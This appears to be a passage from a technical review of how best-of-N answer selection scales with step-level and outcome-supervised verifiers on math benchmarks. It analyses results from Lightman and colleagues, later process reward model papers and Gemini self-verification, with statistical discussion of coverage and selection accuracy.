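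The gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label has a different cause. An answer key marks any solution with the right answer as correct, even if the reasoning is faulty, so the verifier learns to reward some bad steps. The large verifier rejects many of these flawed solutions. Lightman attributed part of the step-level verifier's lead to this labeling problem and the rest to more detailed feedback, though he thought an outcome-supervised verifier might close the remaining gap with much more data.

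The solutions in this comparison were chosen at random, so step labels can give an advantage even without training specifically on convincing wrong answers. The researchers also averaged the results over three training runs, which they couldn't do at full scale. The main weakness is that the large verifier provided two of the three sets of labels. Those labels leave out any errors it routinely misses, so the small verifiers may have learned to miss them too.

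In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that step and outcome supervision gave similar final-answer accuracy on grade-school mathematics, which seemed to disagree with this comparison. The amount of data may explain the difference, as Lightman and colleagues suggested. In their small-scale results, a little step supervision also performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and step supervision performed better once there was more of it.

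### Recent exams

People discuss MATH problems online, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the test problems during pretraining. The researchers removed matching text from their additional mathematical data but couldn't rule out paraphrases. They therefore also tested the large verifiers on AP exams, which cover college-level material taught in American high schools, and on the AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics contests. These exams all appeared after OpenAI compiled the pretraining data. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

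| Exam | Questions | Step-level | Outcome-supervised | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the rows add up to 234.)

The step-level verifier came first on every exam, including two in subjects outside mathematics. The outcome-supervised verifier did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams and beat it overall only because of the contests. These results make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the step-level verifier's lead. They don't show whether its accuracy would have kept rising with more samples on the new questions, because the researchers report results only for N = 100.

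### Mistakes that the verifier missed

With 1,860 solutions to choose from, the step-level verifier still picked a wrong answer on 109 of the 500 problems. Lightman and colleagues don't report coverage, so we can't tell how many of those 109 had a correct solution available. But they published four wrong solutions with errors the verifier missed.

In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. The solution has the correct total of 30 possible sequences but includes only five favourable ones, one for each colour. Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten favourable sequences and the probability is 1/3, not 1/6.

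The other three contain similar slips. In a problem about dog walkers, the generator collects terms on one side of an equation without removing them from the other and gets 2 instead of 5. In another, it converts 31/11111 to a decimal but drops the zeros from the repeating block 00279, so it counts three repeating digits instead of five. In the last, it gives the period of a sequence as 12 terms instead of 10.

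Each solution has one marked error, and the remaining steps follow from it. Multiplying the step probabilities does little to screen out these solutions. A low probability for any step would lower the product, but the verifier has only one chance to detect the error.

The curve can rise despite mistakes like these, depending on how often the generator makes them. A wrong solution that outscores every correct one and appears once in 100 samples lowers accuracy mostly before N gets large. One that appears once in 10,000 samples has only a 17% chance of turning up among 1,860. Errors that appear about once in 1,000 samples are most likely to cause a visible decline in this experiment, because the chance of drawing one rises from 10% with 100 samples to 84% with 1,860. The step-level verifier's curve suggests that such errors affected few problems, or at least fewer than the extra samples helped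 to solve.

### What one pool of 1,860 solutions can measure

To plot accuracy against N, the researchers generated and scored one pool of 1,860 solutions per problem. For each N, they drew many random subsets of that size from the pool and recorded how often the highest-scoring solution in a subset was correct. This works well for small N, because the pool contains 186 separate sets of 10. But it contains only one complete set of 1,000, and two random subsets of that size share 538 solutions on average.

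The solution that ranks first in the whole pool wins whenever a subset contains it. With subsets of N from a pool of M, this happens with probability N/M:

| N | Subsets that return the pool's top solution |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5.4% |
| 500 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 54% |
| 1,860 | 100% |

At N = 1,000, the second-ranked solution is selected another 25% of the time and the third-ranked 11%. The top three solutions for each problem therefore determine about 90% of the estimate, and at N = 1,860 the top-ranked solution determines all of it.

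Moving from N = 1,000 to the full pool changes the selected solution only in the 46% of subsets that lack the top-ranked one. For the curve to rise by one percentage point between those two points, the top-ranked solutions must be correct on about 11 more of the 500 problems than the lower-ranked winners they replace. That margin could easily differ in another pool of 1,860 solutions from the same generator.

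The published graph shows the variation between subsets for N up to 1,000, but this isn't a full measure of uncertainty. Variation between subsets must shrink to zero as N approaches 1,860, simply because the subsets become identical. It also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from testing on only 500 problems. For an accuracy of 78.2%, the standard error from that source is

√(0.782 × 0.218 / 500) = 0.0185,

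or roughly 1.9 percentage points.

The step-level verifier leads the outcome-supervised verifier by 5.8 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, so the lead would be slightly more than two standard errors. The real standard error is probably smaller, because both verifiers chose from the same solutions and likely succeeded or failed on many of the same problems. But this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The researchers trained only one large verifier of each kind for the final comparison, so we don't know how much the gap would change if they repeated the training.

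To judge the shape of the curve, we need to know how many problems switch between right and wrong as N grows. Suppose 15 problems become correct and 10 become wrong between two values of N. Accuracy rises by one point, but the standard error of that rise is also about one point. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large decline by 1,860 samples, but we can't reliably use it to distinguish a slow rise from a plateau near the end.

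### A familiar generator

The same generator wrote all the solutions in PRM800K and the test solutions. The verifier had therefore learned that generator's typical mistakes over ten rounds. The exam questions were new, but their solutions also came from that generator.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), researchers trained a step-level verifier on solutions from Google's PaLM 2-S* model, then used it to select answers from a version of that model they had trained to revise its earlier attempts. It did worse than an outcome-supervised verifier trained on the revising model's own answers. The researchers thought the likely cause was distribution shift, meaning the revising model's solutions differed from those in the step-level verifier's training data.

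This comparison changed both the kind of verifier and its training data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift. But it shows that the advantage of step-level supervision can disappear when the generator changes, even between two versions of one model. The 1,860-sample result is best read as applying to a verifier well matched to its generator.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

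The main experiment judged accuracy only by the final answer, so 78.2% probably overstates how often the verifier selected a fully sound solution. Lightman and colleagues note that the automatic grader also made mistakes, which sometimes caused them to send correct solutions to the labellers as wrong ones.

Counting right answers reached by flawed reasoning as correct probably favors the outcome-supervised verifier, which is trained to reward any solution with the right answer. The step-level verifier learns to prefer sound solutions to ones that reach the right answer by luck, but this preference doesn't raise its score on the test.

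In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how flawed solutions with correct answers affect repeated sampling. They tested models from the Llama and Qwen2.5-Math families on three sets of problems, including 100 from MATH-500. They had people check the reasoning step by step because the language models they tried, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding flaws. A solution counted as flawed if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical, computational or conceptual error. This standard is strict, since an argument can skip a step without saying anything false.

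Flawed solutions with correct answers appeared with every model, dataset and sampling method, and drawing more samples did not fix this. They distorted coverage most, because one such solution among hundreds is enough to count a problem as solved, whereas a selector gets credit for that solution only if it chooses it.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the verifier trained on PRM800K, so we can't use their results to work out how far to lower the 78.2%. If lucky solutions make up a constant share of the verifier's choices as N grows, the curve for sound solutions is lower but still rises. A false rise would require that share to keep growing. This could happen, because a larger sample contains more lucky solutions, but this verifier was trained on human labels to reject the faulty steps those solutions depend on.

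## Do other step-level verifiers show the same rise?

Selection accuracy also keeps rising for some step-level verifiers, but for many it levels off or declines within 128 samples. It rises most steadily with weak generators, which often need dozens of attempts to write a correct solution. Such a rise is poor evidence that the verifier avoids selecting convincing wrong answers. All the verifiers compared below output a score without writing out any reasoning.

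### Step labels without human labellers

Lightman and colleagues paid people to label steps. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a language model instead, and two of the later experiments reuse its labels. To label a step, the model finished the solution from that point eight times, and the step counted as good if at least one attempt reached the correct answer.

This label measures whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, which it can sometimes do even when the step is invalid. Suppose the model recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight attempts recovers is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%, so the faulty step will get a good label more than half the time.

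The verifiers trained on these labels were still useful. Wang, Li and colleagues had them choose among 256 solutions from each of three generators. The selected solutions were correct for 44.5% to 47.0% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 40.4% to 45.3% for outcome-supervised verifiers. These results are for a single N, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy was still rising.

Weighted voting raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.7 to 1.3 points for all three generators and lowered it on GSM8K by 0.8 to 1.2 points. This suggests that the top-scoring solution was less reliable on the harder problems.

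Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, went up to 1,024 samples. They trained generators and verifiers on the three easier levels of MATH and tested them on all five. Their 34-billion-parameter system reached 52.5% on MATH-500. But they relied mainly on weighted voting, because it beat best-of-N. They suspected that best-of-N did worse because their base model was too weak for such hard problems and because picking the single highest score exploited the verifier's mistakes. So the experiment reaches the scale of Lightman and colleagues', but it isn't a second example of best-of-N improving at that scale.

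*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern at a much smaller scale, with a reward model trained on expert solutions. Picking the highest-scoring solution worked best with few samples, and weighted voting worked best as the number approached 16.

### Rises in mathematics, some declines elsewhere

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it also plots best-of-N accuracy for outcome-supervised and step-level verifiers with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The candidates came from two generators, GLM4-9B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

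In mathematics, accuracy generally rose with N for both kinds of verifier, and the step-level ones did better on MATH-500. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems), accuracy sometimes fell as N grew. The smaller step-level verifier did especially badly on GPQA. Hou and colleagues thought noise in the verifiers' scores might explain the declines, but they didn't test this.

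The step labels covered only mathematics. For everything else, even the "step-level" verifiers learned from labels on whole responses. The declines therefore happened where the verifiers had no step supervision, so we can't infer from them how a verifier with step labels for science or programming would have behaved.

### Conditional reward modelling

The most informative curves come from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, who had several verifiers choose from the same solutions and reported coverage at every N. Their own verifier uses a method they call conditional reward modelling. For each step t it predicts h(t), the probability that the solution first goes wrong at that step, given that everything before it was sound. The solution's score is the probability of reaching the end without going wrong:

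score = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step probabilities, so the main novelty is in the training. Training raises the product for correct solutions and lowers it for wrong ones, where it also teaches the verifier to place the first error at the labelled step. The final answer therefore affects how the verifier judges every step.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with an ordinary step-level verifier, which classifies each step separately and takes the lowest step score as the solution's score, and with PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution. They trained all three on the Math-Shepherd data.

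### The published curves

The table also includes *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which reports only averages over N. Where an entry has several figures, they are the accuracy at 8 samples, at the peak if it matters, and at 128 samples.

| Experiment | Verifier's base model | Source of step labels | Generator | Benchmark | Largest N | Shape |
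|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Li and colleagues | LLaMA2-70B, LLemma-34B | Model completions | LLaMA2-70B, LLemma-34B, DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 256 | Results for one N |
| Sun and colleagues | Llemma-34B | People or model completions, easy problems only | Llemma-34B | MATH-500 | 1,024 | Best-of-N worse than weighted voting |
| Hou and colleagues | GLM, 9B and 32B | Model completions | GLM4-9B-chat, Llama3-8B-Instruct | MATH-500, GSM8K | 64 | Mostly rising |
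| Hou and colleagues | GLM, 9B and 32B | None for these subjects | The same two | GPQA, LiveCodeBench | 64 | Mixed, some falling |
| Zhang and colleagues, conditional | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 128 | Rising: 35.6, 41.6 |
| Ordinary | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 128 | Rising: 34.0, 38.0 |
| PQM | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH-500 | 128 | Rising: 36.4, 40.4 |
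| Conditional | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Flat after 16: 53.0, 56.6 |
| Ordinary | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Flat: 54.2, 54.6 |
| PQM | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Slow rise: 53.2, 55.8 |
| Conditional | Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Nearly flat: 49.4, 50.6 |
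| Ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Rise, then fall: 48.0, 49.8, 47.6 |
| PQM | Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Falling: 51.0, 48.4 |
| Conditional, 10% of first-error labels | Qwen2.5-3B | Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 128 | Falling: 52.4, 47.6 |
| Gan and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | People, plus outcome labels | Six models | MATH-500 | 128 | Averages only |

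Very few of these experiments go beyond a few hundred samples. Only Sun and colleagues reach 1,000, and the 2025 and 2026 papers stop at 128. A convincing wrong answer that the generator writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 12% chance of appearing among 128 samples, compared with 84% among the 1,860 in Lightman and colleagues' experiment. We therefore can't learn much from the recent curves about the rare mistakes that the larger experiment could have exposed.

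Some of the differences in the table are also small. One percentage point on MATH-500 is five problems, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Why curves rise with a weak generator

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the shape of the curve depended on the generator. With MetaMath-Mistral-7B, the weaker of their two generators, all three verifiers gained at least four points between 8 and 128 samples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy mostly levelled off early. They attributed the difference to coverage, because a weak generator often fails to produce a single correct solution in eight attempts, which leaves the verifier nothing correct to choose. More samples make a correct solution more likely. A strong generator usually produces one early on, so it benefits less from further sampling.

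Their figures for the conditional verifier let us check how much of the new coverage turned into accuracy:

| | Weak generator, N = 8 | Weak generator, N = 128 | Strong generator, N = 8 | Strong generator, N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 53.0% | 80.4% | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Selection accuracy | 35.6% | 41.6% | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Conditional selection accuracy | 67% | 52% | 72% | 63% |

With the weak generator, overall accuracy rose more even though conditional selection accuracy fell further. Coverage grew by 27 points, while overall accuracy grew by only six.

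The drop in conditional selection accuracy doesn't prove that the verifier did worse on any problem. The problems that enter coverage between 8 and 128 samples are hard, with perhaps one correct solution in a hundred, and they would pull the conditional figure down even if nothing changed on the others. The verifier may have kept all its earlier successes and picked correct solutions for about a fifth of the newly covered problems, or it may have lost some earlier successes and gained more new ones. We would need per-problem results to tell which happened.

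Coverage can't be the whole explanation either. With the strong generator, coverage rose after 16 samples from 79.2% to 90.2%, while the conditional verifier's accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 56.6%. A perfect verifier would have gained 11 points. The curve flattened because the verifier either failed to recognise the new correct solutions or lost as many problems as it gained.

The best-of-N formulas show that accuracy can keep rising for longer when the generator is weaker. Verifier B, from the earlier invented example, gives its top score to 1% of wrong responses and only 0.1% of correct ones. On a question that the generator solves 70% of the time, B's accuracy peaks at 6 samples. The peak moves to 11 samples if the solve rate is 30%, and to about 22 if it is 2%. A plot from 8 to 16 samples would therefore show B's accuracy falling at the 70% solve rate and rising at the 2% rate, even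 though B's faults are the same.

The strong generator's results on GSM-Plus, a variant of GSM8K, also fit the coverage explanation. Coverage rose by only 6.3 points between 8 and 128 samples, and none of the six step-level curves changed by more than one point. Zhang and colleagues also trained the three kinds of verifier on questions in biology, business, health, history and physics. Between 16 and 64 samples, seven of the 15 curves rose, seven fell and one ended where it started.

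The two generators are different models, so differences besides strength could also explain the contrast. For example, one may write solutions more like those the verifiers were trained on.

### Step-level verifiers that get worse

We need to hold the generator fixed to see how much the verifier itself matters. Zhang and colleagues did this when they varied how many of the wrong training solutions had their first error labeled. They trained every version of the conditional verifier on the same number of solutions and tested each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator.

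| Share of first-error labels used | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 25% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

When the verifier was trained without first-error labels, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, a net loss of 44 problems, while coverage rose by 16. At 128 samples it did worse than majority voting, which got 44.8%. It learned only from final answers, so it is really an outcome-supervised verifier that scores each step.

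The version with 10% of the labels is a step-level verifier, and it also declined, by 4.8 points. It was 0.6 points behind the fully labelled version at 8 samples and 9 points behind at 128. Anyone who compared the verifiers at 8 samples would have picked the one with half the labels, and might reasonably have concluded that labels beyond the first 10% hardly mattered.

The ordinary step-level verifier showed a similar weakness when Zhang and colleagues cut its step labels to a quarter. Its accuracy rose from 53.0% at 8 samples to 54.6% at 32, then dropped to 50.8% at 128. Accuracy could also fall with the full set of labels. With Llama-3.1-8B as its base model, PQM lost 2.6 points between 8 and 128 samples, while the conditional verifier with the same base model and training data gained 1.2.

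### What an average over N hides

The verifiers so far treat a solution as lost after its first error, but some generators notice their mistakes and correct them. Gan and colleagues designed a verifier that allows for this. At each step it predicts a break probability, that a sound solution goes wrong, and a repair probability, that a faulty one gets back on track. If p is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, then afterwards it is

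p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair.

One of their examples is a solution that rationalises the denominator of 7/√75. The fourth step describes cancelling a factor of 7 that the denominator doesn't have. Its break probability is 0.600, and the score drops from 0.987 to 0.399. The next step simplifies √75 correctly, with a break probability of 0.018 and a repair probability of 0.682, so the score rises to 0.399 × 0.982 + 0.601 × 0.682 = 0.80. The final score is 0.999, and the answer is right. A verifier that used the lowest score would have given this solution 0.399.

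Gan and colleagues trained this verifier on a fifth of OpenAI's human-labelled solutions, mixed with three times as many solutions labelled only as right or wrong. They tested it with six generators, using 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples, but published only the average accuracy across those five sample counts. The last column is for an ordinary verifier trained on the human step labels alone.

| Generator | One sample | Break-and-repair verifier, average | Ordinary verifier, average |
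|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 43.6% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 51.6% | 63.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.8% | 78.3% | 76.0% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 69.0% | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 84.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 83.3% | 79.9% |

Best-of-N clearly helped compared with one sample, and it helped most with the weakest generator. But an average can't show whether accuracy rose or fell between 8 and 128 samples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the strong generator and the Qwen base model, the ordinary verifier and PQM have almost identical averages, 54.7% and 54.6%, but the ordinary verifier gained 0.4 points over that range while PQM gained 2.6.

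In one case the average does show a decline. With the DeepSeek generator, the ordinary verifier averaged 46.0%, below the 51.6% the generator gets with a single sample. So for at least one N between 8 and 128, selecting with this verifier was less accurate than taking a single sample. The break-and-repair verifier averaged 63.3% with the same generator, but we don't know whether it was still improving at N = 128.

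Gan and colleagues also tested how well the verifiers could find the first error in a solution on the ProcessBench benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step supervision, scored 70.5, and a verifier trained only on final outcomes scored 37.6. In best-of-N, they averaged 74.1% and 73.9% across the six generators. A verifier can evidently be poor at locating errors and still rank whole solutions well, at least up to 128 samples.

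## Why did a model checking its own answers do better when it sampled more?

A general-purpose model can choose among its own answers without being trained as a verifier, if it checks each answer enough times. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 responses to each question and then check them. On contest mathematics and logic puzzles, accuracy was still rising at 200 responses, whereas majority voting had levelled off at far fewer.

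More surprisingly, conditional selection accuracy also rose. Among questions with at least one correct response, the model picked a correct one more often when it had more responses to choose from. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling, and they credit it to larger samples being more likely to contain better-written correct solutions. The rise is evidence that the model's highest scores were fairly reliable, but it doesn't show that the model got better at judging individual responses, because a verifier that scores each response the same way at every sample size can produce the same curve.

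### How the model chose an answer

The method needs only prompts. The model answers the question 200 times, then checks each response 50 times. Each check ends with a yes or no on whether the final answer is correct, and a response's score is the share of its checks that ended in yes.

Each check is a long conversation in which the model is prompted to start by assuming that the response is right and to rewrite it as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs. The model then goes through the rewritten proof sentence by sentence and lists any suspicious claims. For each claim, it works out whether the final answer depends on it and tries to prove both the claim and a corrected version. It reports a fatal error only if the correction changes the final answer or undermines the whole approach.

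When the three highest-scoring responses are within five percentage points of each other and disagree on the answer, the model compares them in pairs, looking for where the two solutions diverge and deciding which one is right there. It makes each comparison 100 times, and the response that wins the most pairings becomes the system's answer.

Checking is expensive. One check on an AIME question takes about 13,000 output tokens, so 200 responses with 50 checks each take 130 million tokens, or about $650 at the public price. On the other benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues began with ten checks per response, dropped responses that averaged below 0.2, and kept no more than 15 responses with the same final answer. This cut the cost to about $200 a question. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the verifier would cut it to $12.

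### Which benchmarks improved

The AIME questions came from one 2024 exam, and the MATH questions were the usual 500. The other two sets came from LiveBench, a public benchmark. Its mathematics questions are a mix of contest problems, computer-generated exercises and proofs with gaps to fill, and its reasoning questions are logic puzzles. The table gives the number of questions solved, with coverage calculated from the paper's results for each question type.

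| | AIME | MATH-500 | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 15 | 500 | 200 | 140 |
| One response | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Self-verification, no comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Self-verification with comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Coverage at 200 | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

(One of the paper's tables gives the AIME total as 14, but the exam has 15 questions.)

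Majority voting over more responses would not have closed the gap. With 1,000 responses, it solved 3 questions on AIME, 460 on MATH, 120 on LiveBench Math and 73 on LiveBench Reasoning. On AIME, majority voting did no better with 10,000 responses than with 50.

Each of the main results comes from a single run because of the cost. Self-verification solved twice as many AIME questions as voting, but that is a difference of four questions. If the methods disagreed only on those four and were equally good, self-verification would still win all four one time in 16. Its gain of 22 questions on LiveBench Reasoning is much harder to attribute to chance. Voting missed 62 questions that had a correct response available, so self-verification could have gained at most those 62 and lost at most 40 others. Even in that worst case, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.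 The LiveBench Math result adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because that benchmark also draws on the 2024 AIME.

Zhao and colleagues also compared Gemini with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. By the published scores, o1-preview did worse than Gemini with self-verification on all four benchmarks, by 39 questions on MATH and by one to four questions on each of the others. But when the researchers ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning instead of the published 67%, which would put it ahead of Gemini's 69%. On AIME, it scored 26% instead of the published 44%.

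The gains varied with the type of question. On puzzles about who is lying, self-verification solved 45 of 49, compared with 37 for the vote. On spatial puzzles, the model produced at least one correct response for 43 of 45, but self-verification chose a correct one for 21.

On LiveBench's Olympiad questions, self-verification did slightly worse than voting, solving 10 of 44 instead of 11. Each question gives a proof with its formulas removed and a numbered list of those formulas. The answer is the order in which the formulas fill the gaps, which in one case is a sequence of 36 numbers. Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to this format, because their prompts ask the model to state its final answer as a theorem, and a list of formula numbers can't easily be rewritten as one. A difference of one question means little, but 20 of the 44 questions had at least one correct response, so self-verification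 had plenty of room to do better than voting.

### A correct answer that appeared once in 200

The paper's example of a rare correct answer comes from problem 11 on the AIME exam. The problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers add up to 300 and also satisfy

a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000.

Both conditions hold exactly when at least one of the three numbers is 100, which gives 601 triples. Only one of Gemini's 200 responses reached this answer. Another 124 answered 1, the count if you find only the triple (100, 100, 100).

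The correct response, with the answer 601, passed 49 of its 50 checks, for a score of 0.98. The next best answer, 6, scored 0.76, and no response with the answer 1 scored above 0.36. Self-verification therefore returned 601, while voting returned 1.

A single check per response would probably have failed here. A wrong response with a score of 0.76 passes a check about three times in four, and some of the 124 responses with the answer 1 would probably have passed too. The correct response would then have tied with several wrong ones. With fifty checks, the scores were precise enough to separate them.

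This one response also accounts for part of the rise on AIME. Zhao and colleagues drew their smaller samples from the same 200 responses, so a sample of N contains the correct one with probability N/200. If the model selects it whenever it is present, it adds 3.3 percentage points to AIME accuracy at N = 100 and 6.7 at N = 200. With only 15 questions, the shape of the AIME curve, which they describe as a power law, depends heavily on a few rare solutions like this one.

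When correct answers are this rare, an accepted answer is usually hard to trust. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, and a yes/no verifier accepts every correct response and 5% of wrong ones, 91% of accepted responses are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted responses and found that the share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts the model had needed.

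Gemini avoided this because it scored responses on a scale. At the same solve rate, a response with a given score is more likely right than wrong only if a correct response is more than 199 times as likely as a wrong one to get that score. The AIME example suggests that a score of 0.98 may have met that standard on this problem, but we can't estimate from one success, chosen for illustration, how often it would on other problems.

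### Comparing and rewriting

The comparisons between close candidates helped most on the two larger mathematics benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench Math, where they added ten correct answers each. They added only three on LiveBench Reasoning and one on AIME. Without them, self-verification solved 457 MATH questions, three fewer than the vote.

On MATH, the three highest-scoring responses averaged nearly 90%. With 50 independent checks, the standard error of a 90% score is about 4 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two responses is mostly noise. Picking the highest-scoring response in such a group is close to picking at random. Comparing two responses directly gives the model new information, because a disagreement between them shows where to look for a mistake.

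A finer scale can also separate close candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge pairs of attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. Increasing the number of score levels from 1 to 20 raised the model's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%.

The evidence for rewriting is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested four versions of their checking prompts on 1,080 responses to 54 hard MATH questions and 120 responses to six AIME questions. They checked each response 20 times and used a cut-off to turn the results into one verdict. Their table calls a correct response marked wrong a "false positive" and a wrong response marked correct a "false negative", the reverse of the usual meanings. Here are the same results with the errors described in words:

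| Checking prompt | MATH: correct rejected | MATH: wrong accepted | AIME: correct rejected | AIME: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Parts checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

The swap can easily mislead a reader when the paper says that false positives generally do more damage. The paper means that rejecting correct responses generally does more damage than accepting wrong ones, which is the opposite of what the claim would mean under the usual definitions.

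Leaving out the rewriting raised error rates by one or two points on MATH and four or five on AIME. The AIME difference is a few responses from six questions. These error rates also depend on the cut-off, so they don't directly measure how well the verifier orders the highest-scoring responses, which is what matters for best-of-N. The researchers didn't report selection accuracy without rewriting, so we don't know how much rewriting contributed to the rise in accuracy with N.

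The paper also tested a weaker verifier on the same candidates. When Gemini 1.5 Flash checked and compared Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses, the system solved 7 questions on AIME, 456 on MATH, 119 on LiveBench Math and 84 on LiveBench Reasoning. When Pro checked its own responses, the system solved 8, 467, 135 and 97. The paper claims that the cheaper combination matches or beats a vote over Pro's responses, but on MATH it solved four fewer questions than the vote did.

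Flash could also do better by checking its own responses than by voting among them. With checking, it solved 5 AIME questions instead of 3, 445 on MATH instead of 440, and 104 on LiveBench Math instead of 92. On LiveBench Reasoning, both methods solved 84.

### Implicit scaling

Adding responses makes a correct one more likely to appear, but it also gives the verifier more wrong ones to reject. To isolate the second effect, Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy only for questions with at least one correct response, which they call ambiguous questions. They gave every response 50 checks and left out the comparisons. They expected accuracy on these questions to fall as the number of responses grew, but it rose.

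They attribute the improvement to differences among correct responses. One may justify every step, while another reaches the right answer but skips an important argument or makes a harmless mistake. The verifier is more likely to reject the second. Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one correct response is rigorous enough to pass nearly every check.

But larger samples also contain more polished wrong responses. More sampling helps only if good writing raises the highest-scoring correct response above the highest-scoring wrong one, and the explanation includes no reason to expect that. The same comparison determines whether any fixed verifier's selection accuracy keeps rising with more samples.

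### The same rise from a verifier that never changes

The invented verifiers A and B from earlier make this easy to test. Each scores every response alone, and they have almost the same error rates overall, but A gives its top score mainly to correct responses and B gives it mainly to wrong ones. The generator solves the question 30% of the time. Dividing selection accuracy by coverage gives the following:

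| N | Coverage | A: selection accuracy | A: conditional selection accuracy | B: conditional selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 88% | 87% |
| 8 | 94% | 77% | 81% | 76% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 84% | 84% | 71% |
| 64 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 51% |
| 256 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 16% |

Conditional selection accuracy is always 100% at N = 1, however bad the verifier is. If the only response is correct, the verifier has to pick it, and if it is wrong, the question doesn't count. With more responses, the verifier can make mistakes, so A's accuracy falls to 81% at N = 8. It then rises to 98%.

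A judges responses the same way throughout that climb, but larger sets are more likely to contain a response with its top score, where it makes fewer mistakes. At N = 8, only 22% of sets contain one, so the winner is usually a response with the middle score, which is correct 75% of the time. At N = 256, almost every set contains a response with the top score, which is correct 98% of the time.

This is an effect of order statistics, the mathematics of ranked values in a random sample. The effect can raise or lower conditional selection accuracy. B's keeps falling with more samples because its top scores are unreliable.

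The calculation applies closely to the Gemini curves, because the model checked each response without seeing the others. The curves leave out the comparisons, the only step in which one response could affect the judgement of another. The result is an increase in conditional selection accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as an increase in verification accuracy. The model could have made the same mistakes on individual responses at every N.

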